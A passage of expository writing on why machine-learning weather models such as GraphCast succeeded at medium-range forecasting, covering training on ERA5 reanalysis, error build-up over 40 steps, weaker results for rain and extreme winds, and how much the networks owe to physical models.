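Medium-range prediction became one of machine learning's fastest successes in weather forecasting. Rasp and Thuerey had suggested judging where machine learning would succeed by how much training data exists and how much room the physical models leave for improvement. They thought medium-range prediction a poor prospect on both counts, since physical models were already very good at it. Their criteria were sensible, but counting days of weather greatly understated the amount of data, and the quality of the physical models was partly an advantage because those models had produced the training archive.

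Weather forecasting also suited neural networks in other ways. The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws every year, so data from 1979 is still useful for training, and a version of GraphCast trained only on data through 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021. Each training example also contains a very large amount of data, and researchers can score a forecast simply by comparing it with ERA5, without human judgement. The networks are trained to minimize almost the same quantity as the usual score, RMSE, so progress in training directly improved their scores.

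Predicting a single six-hour step is also fairly easy. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast and the spherical successor to FourCastNet still did well with their central part cut to a single layer. They take this as a sign that a nearly linear calculation can describe much of the change over six hours. Most of the difficulty of a ten-day forecast, then, lies in keeping small errors from building up over 40 steps.

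These conditions were weaker for rain and record-breaking winds, and the networks did less well on both. ERA5 records rain poorly, and record-breaking winds have few examples and little weight in an average score. Other causes play a part in both cases, but the pattern suggests that progress is less likely to be as fast on problems with sparse records or no agreed score.

Subramanian and colleagues relate their work to the "bitter lesson", a broader claim that progress in many fields of AI has come from more data, larger models and more computing, not from more elaborate designs. In weather forecasting, plain transformers caught up with specialized ones, which supports the claim about elaborate designs. The evidence only partly supports the claim about scale, because Keisler's $370 model achieved a lot through a better formulation without scale, and the two largest runs in Subramanian and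 colleagues' study ran short of data.

### What the networks took from physical models

The ERA5 archive was the product of decades of work on physical forecasting. A network trained only on raw observations would have had to learn how to fill the gaps between them as well as how the weather changes. ECMWF had already filled those gaps with the IFS when it produced the archive. The networks therefore benefited from much of what meteorologists had learned about the atmosphere, even though they were not given the equations.

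Machine-learning weather models did not need built-in physical constraints to score well. Schultz and colleagues had expected success to depend on such constraints, though they left open how many would be needed. Keisler enforced no conservation laws and was somewhat surprised that his forecasts stayed stable for six days. GraphCast predicts all its variables with one network, whereas Schultz and colleagues had expected a separate network for each group of forecast products.

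The models of 2022 and 2023 did not prove them wrong on their main question, because those models replaced only one step in the forecasting process and still relied on data assimilation for their starting states, as Rasp and Thuerey had foreseen in 2020. Chantry and colleagues therefore saw the networks' success as a reason to combine them with physical models, and expected ECMWF to keep running both.
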